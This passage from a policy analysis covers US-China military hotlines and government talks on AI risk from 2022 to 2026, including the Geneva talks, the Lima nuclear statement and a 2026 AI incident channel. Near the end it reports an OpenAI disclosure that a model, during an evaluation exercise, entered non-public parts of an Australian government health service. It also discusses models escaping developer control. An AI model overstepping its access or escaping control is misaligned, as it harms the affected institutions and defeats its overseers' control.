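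Such meetings may matter more to analysts than they did in 2022. In his July 2026 essay, Morris warned that as authoritative Chinese texts become scarce, less capable analysts are likely to assume that the PLA thinks as Americans do. He wasn't writing about the talks, but if Washington can no longer learn from books how Chinese officers understand escalation, meetings where those officers have to define their terms become a useful source. PLA scholars also visited the US National Defense University that June for a research exchange.

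### Did encounters become safer?

The 180-odd risky intercepts that US forces recorded over the two years to 2023 average about one every four days. In April 2024, as the maritime talks resumed, a senior American military officer told reporters that he and his colleagues had seen "a reduction in unsafe behavior" by Chinese aircraft and ships "over the last several months". He gave no figure, so the periods before and after cannot be properly compared.

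The maritime talks cannot explain a decline that began before they were held. The summit might, if Xi's decision to improve relations led to squadrons being told to keep their distance. Or the decline may have started earlier in the autumn, when both governments were preparing for the meeting, but "several months" is too vague to tell. The number of reported risky approaches also depends on how many patrols the Americans fly and which approaches they judge to be risky. A fair test of the talks would need monthly counts, compared with the number of flights, from well before November 2023 until well after April 2024.

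The decline suggests that much of the earlier behaviour was deliberate. If pilots became more careful within a few months of a political decision, their superiors could probably have restrained them sooner. Hotlines and safety reviews are designed for misunderstandings, and they help less when one side takes risks on purpose to discourage the other's patrols. This supports Morris's reading of Chinese crisis behaviour, although a vague remark by one official is weak evidence for it.

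The improvement also applied only to encounters with US forces. Another official said at the same briefing that China was still acting "very dangerously and unlawfully" towards Philippine operations.

### Refusals and purges

Dong declined to meet Austin in November 2024, the first breakdown in the talks in a year, as Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*. Around the same time, the PLA turned down a call from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Pentagon's report to Congress describes that request as "denied" in one place and "ignored" in another. The difference matters for Morris's argument because the PLA sends a message when it refuses a call, but may leave one unanswered only because nobody has permission to answer.

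The maritime officers still met that month. Beijing had cancelled working-level talks as punishment in 2022, but this time it withheld its senior officials and let the technical talks continue. The Pentagon concluded from China's record that Beijing uses military contacts "to punish or reward the United States" rather than valuing them for stability. It also reported that China had pushed for contact throughout 2024, especially at the working level, to gauge and influence American intentions. Both findings fit Morris's view that Chinese leaders talk when it helps them. They also suggest that the lower-level channels are more durable than he might have expected, because China learns something from them.

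Chinese purges have separately disrupted the talks. The Diplomat judged in 2024 that Dong's appointment had brought "a degree of stability" to the top of the PLA after the fall of two former defence ministers, Li Shangfu and Wei Fenghe. Later purges have weakened that judgement. In October 2025 China's defence ministry announced that the Party had expelled nine senior officers, including Lin Xiangyang, who commanded the Eastern theater when Morris was recommending a line to it. In January 2026 the ministry announced investigations of Liu Zhenli, Brown's counterpart in the first call after Woodside, and of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had met Zhang in 2024, in what was arguably that year's most important military contact because Zhang, unlike Dong, had real authority over the PLA.

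The purges make it hard for American commanders to build rapport with Chinese officers. A commander who had got to know Lin in 2024 would have had to start again with Yang. The purges probably also make the remaining officers more reluctant to speak to foreigners without written approval. Morris has followed the removals since 2023, but he does not appear to have published anything on how they affect the channels.

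### Military contacts under Trump

The return of Donald Trump in January 2025 did not end the talks. Pete Hegseth, his defense secretary, met Dong in Kuala Lumpur at the end of October 2025, and wrote on X soon afterwards that they had agreed to set up military channels to deconflict and de-escalate any problems. The Pentagon used similar language in the preface to its report that year, promising "a wider range of military-to-military communications". The preface also said that Washington did not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China". At the Singapore defence conference in 2026, Hegseth criticised China less than before and left Taiwan out of his speech, a change of tone that Zhou (2026) examined in *Does Pete Hegseth’s volte-face on China reflect an America in decline?*

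Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Associated Press said the one-page Chinese statement gave little detail. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the AP that the emphasis on working-level and military talks suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported.

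By Morris's standard, the memorandum's value would depend on whether it requires each side to acknowledge an urgent message, and how quickly. A promise to "strengthen communication" would add nothing to what a PLA duty officer was required to do in 2022.

The crisis-communications group took up related questions in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's international cooperation office discussed "additional channels" and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America. In Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026), Chen Xi, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, called it the group's fourth meeting, so a third must have taken place in the two years since October 2024. Reporters asked Chen about a possible visit to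 China by Hegseth and Paparo. In the reply Xinhua carried, he said China "values strategic communication" but did not confirm a trip.

The memorandum was moving slowly. Tserkovny (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, reports second-hand that the South China Morning Post's sources blamed disagreements within the Trump administration. If the sources were right, the delay this time came from Washington. Morris and Marcrum had wanted Washington to fix its own decision process before anyone set up another hotline.

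Xi and Trump met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, and agreed to draw up an action plan for what both governments now call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that they also agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Shanghai that week, officers from the two militaries held their second maritime working group of the year and the annual plenary. They reviewed how well each side had followed the shared rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and set the agenda for the 2027 working group, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting,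 annual talks* (2026).

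## The government talks on AI risk after Woodside

Biden and Xi also agreed at Woodside that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI systems. They set no date or agenda, and neither promised anything about how his country would build or use the technology. Biden told reporters that experts from both sides would discuss "risk and safety issues", but he did not elaborate in a press conference mostly about fentanyl, Taiwan and Gaza, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). The military channels already had names and past rounds to copy, but AI was a new item between the two governments, and their diplomats had yet to work out what the talks were for.

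### The ban that never came

Four days before the summit, the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense reported that specialists were sceptical of the word "ban" because neither country had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit. Matt Murray, the US ambassador to APEC, also told reporters before the summit that he did not expect an agreement on AI.

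Biden and Xi announced no ban and set up no formal talks on AI in nuclear command and control, the systems leaders use to learn of an attack and order a response. Jake Sullivan would keep discussing the issue with Wang Yi, according to a New York Times report quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*.

The American request was modest. Washington had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for any decision to use nuclear weapons, so a joint pledge would have required nothing new from it. Lawfare suggests that this may have made the pledge less attractive to Beijing, which would have made a concession without getting anything new in return. Negotiators also tend to value an offer less when it comes from an adversary. Both explanations are guesses about Chinese motives, and other countries were hesitant too. The State Department included a similar promise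 in a February 2023 draft declaration on military AI, but had removed it by November because some governments were not ready to endorse it.

### Geneva, May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Woodside. Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, described them as mid-level and wrote a week later that both governments had set low expectations. But Keaten and Chan's Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, called the American envoys high-level. The Americans raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others. The Chinese objected to "restrictions and pressure" on their AI industry, mainly meaning the US export controls that keep the most advanced chips out of China. A spokesperson for the National Security Council nonetheless called the exchange "candid and constructive".

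People who attended later described the talks much less politely. Four of them told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation had arrived with high hopes, according to its May 2026 article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. The Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

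Part of the trouble was that the two governments sent different kinds of experts. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while Beijing sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Ryan Hass, a former White House official now at the Brookings Institution, called the meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) because the two sides had not agreed beforehand on an agenda or goals.

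If Hass is right, better groundwork could have saved the meeting. But Sullivan thinks Chinese officials at the time found talk of losing control of AI abstract and not very urgent. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubts that they were so indifferent. He believes China was behind in the race for the most capable models, and not by choice, which would give its diplomats a reason to play down the dangers and ask for chips. These accounts come mostly from the American side, but the Chinese government's summary of the meeting confirms that export controls were a major complaint. Better groundwork would probably have made the meeting calmer, but it could not have removed that dispute.

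The Biden administration never held a second round.

### What the Lima statement covers

Biden and Xi reached one agreement on AI before Biden left office. In Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said so before, according to the NPR report *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (NHPR, 2024). Sullivan later described the agreement as "a breaking of the seal". Xi also criticised the export controls at the meeting, so the two governments could evidently agree on a narrow point without settling the dispute that had dominated the Geneva talks.

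The Lima statement probably came more from private conversations between Sullivan and Wang than from the Geneva talks. The nuclear question had gone to the two men after Woodside, and the known accounts of Geneva are about misuse, runaway AI and chips. However, nobody involved has published a full account.

The statement is also narrow. The two sides agreed only on who decides to use nuclear weapons, although the Los Angeles Times wrote that they had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. As Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani explained in an October 2025 paper for RSIS, nuclear command systems also detect launches, gather intelligence, prepare plans and keep equipment working. Both countries have been exploring AI for such tasks, which the statement does not restrict. The statement is a political declaration, not a treaty.

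The gap could matter in a crisis. According to Mennesson and Harjani, an AI system used to detect missiles might mistake space debris or a routine rocket launch for an attack, partly because secrecy limits the data available to train it. Officers under pressure may then defer to the system because its answer looks precise and neutral. If a president ordered a nuclear strike because of that warning, the order would still comply with the letter of what Biden and Xi agreed.

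### The Trump administration changes its mind

Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI dialogue but found them uninterested. They became interested in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that people in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Before Trump's visit to Beijing that May, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the two governments were exploring an emergency channel for AI. Semafor credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting the plan for a dialogue. Semafor also quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who doubted that China could be trusted and feared that talks would lead to theft of intellectual property.

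Trump and Xi announced in Beijing that their governments would resume official talks on AI. Preparations continued over the summer, and Asia Times (2026) expected frontier risks and intellectual property to top the agenda when Xi visited Washington. A week before the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was open to discussing "shared risks", according to *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

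The new dialogue met for the first time that weekend, while Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng were in New York to prepare the summit. American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on Sunday 20 September, according to Agence France-Presse in eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) described the channel as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description leaves out the Geneva talks, unless the ministry meant only the first dialogue within the trade consultations, where this one took place.

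He Lifeng far outranks the officials who went to Geneva, and in that setting he and Bessent can discuss chips and safety together instead of arguing about whether chips belong on the agenda. But AI safety is now part of the same negotiations as tariffs. If the trade talks collapse, the AI talks could end too, just as Beijing stopped cooperating on drugs and climate in 2022 because it was angry about Taiwan.

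During Xi's state visit, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Their announcements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, are nearly identical. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. It also said the two leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing wrote "in November" and used "AI", as did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The choice of name is probably harmless, but the lack of any definition of an "incident" is more serious because each government could decide for itself what it had to report.

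### What the dialogue covers, and whether it met again

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the talks in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary did not list these subjects. The governments had not said who would staff the incident channel, what would trigger an alert or what should happen afterwards.

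Chinese officials seem to have been thinking about the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October article from a Chinese state-media account, reports that people involved in the negotiations blamed a lack of time in September and planned to take up specific questions in November. It called for the two sides to agree first on which situations count as a "major risk" and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), from Hong Kong's Sing Tao Daily, had also reported that runaway AI agents would be a main subject. In Geneva, Chinese delegates had reportedly treated that danger as theoretical.

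It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, and a Caixin caption a week later still described the round as due that month. The governments may count Trump and Xi's conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November as the round, since Bessent had expected that meeting to advance the dialogue.

The main AI result from Shenzhen was the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described afterwards. It could go well beyond Lima, but he described it in two ways in the same interview. According to Lawder and Chiacu, he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a target. Definitions matter even more because China has used "autonomous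 weapon" to mean only a system that no human oversees and nobody can switch off, which excludes almost everything a military would want to build. Xi called in Shenzhen for keeping AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), a more general aim than the rule Bessent described.

The old dispute over chips continued. In the same week as the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed AI chips and export controls among the remaining disagreements.

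### Which of Morris's doubts would apply

Morris and Marcrum's 2022 article is about military hotlines, so what it implies for an AI channel is an inference.

Their point about clearance applies most directly. A Chinese official who learned that a Chinese model had escaped its developers' control would presumably need permission from party leaders before telling Washington, because the message would admit a failure at home. This could be a worse problem than an unanswered hotline, because American officers at least knew when the PLA did not pick up. An AI alert depends on the country where the incident happened choosing to send it, and if Beijing kept quiet, Washington might never find out. American officials could be just as reluctant to report an escaped American model, and they might first have to hear about it from a private company.

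If the governments agreed in advance on a list of reportable incidents and a deadline, as Yuyuan Tantian suggests, a duty officer could send or acknowledge an alert without waiting for a political decision each time. That would be close to the "copy, confirm receipt" that Morris hoped to get from the PLA in 2024.

Morris also doubts that the two sides want the same things from a conversation. His doubt fits the Geneva talks well but may fit the new ones less well. Singer points out that China has invested more in AI safety since Geneva, and that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Both governments also have reason to fear criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But Chinese negotiators still want chips, and Bessent still considers an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

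These doubts apply much less to the scheduled dialogue. Delegates can clear their positions before they travel, and nobody needs an answer within the hour. Defining a "major risk" from AI would also resemble the talks on the word "crisis" that Morris and Marcrum recommended. Such meetings can still fail, as the one in Geneva did, but diplomats can partly fix the causes in advance.

The incident channel faces its hardest case when nobody knows at first whether an event is an accident. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company reported no evidence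 that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese government network, party leaders would have had to decide whether to believe an American message calling it a mistake, and they might have taken as long to reply as they did after the EP-3 collision.
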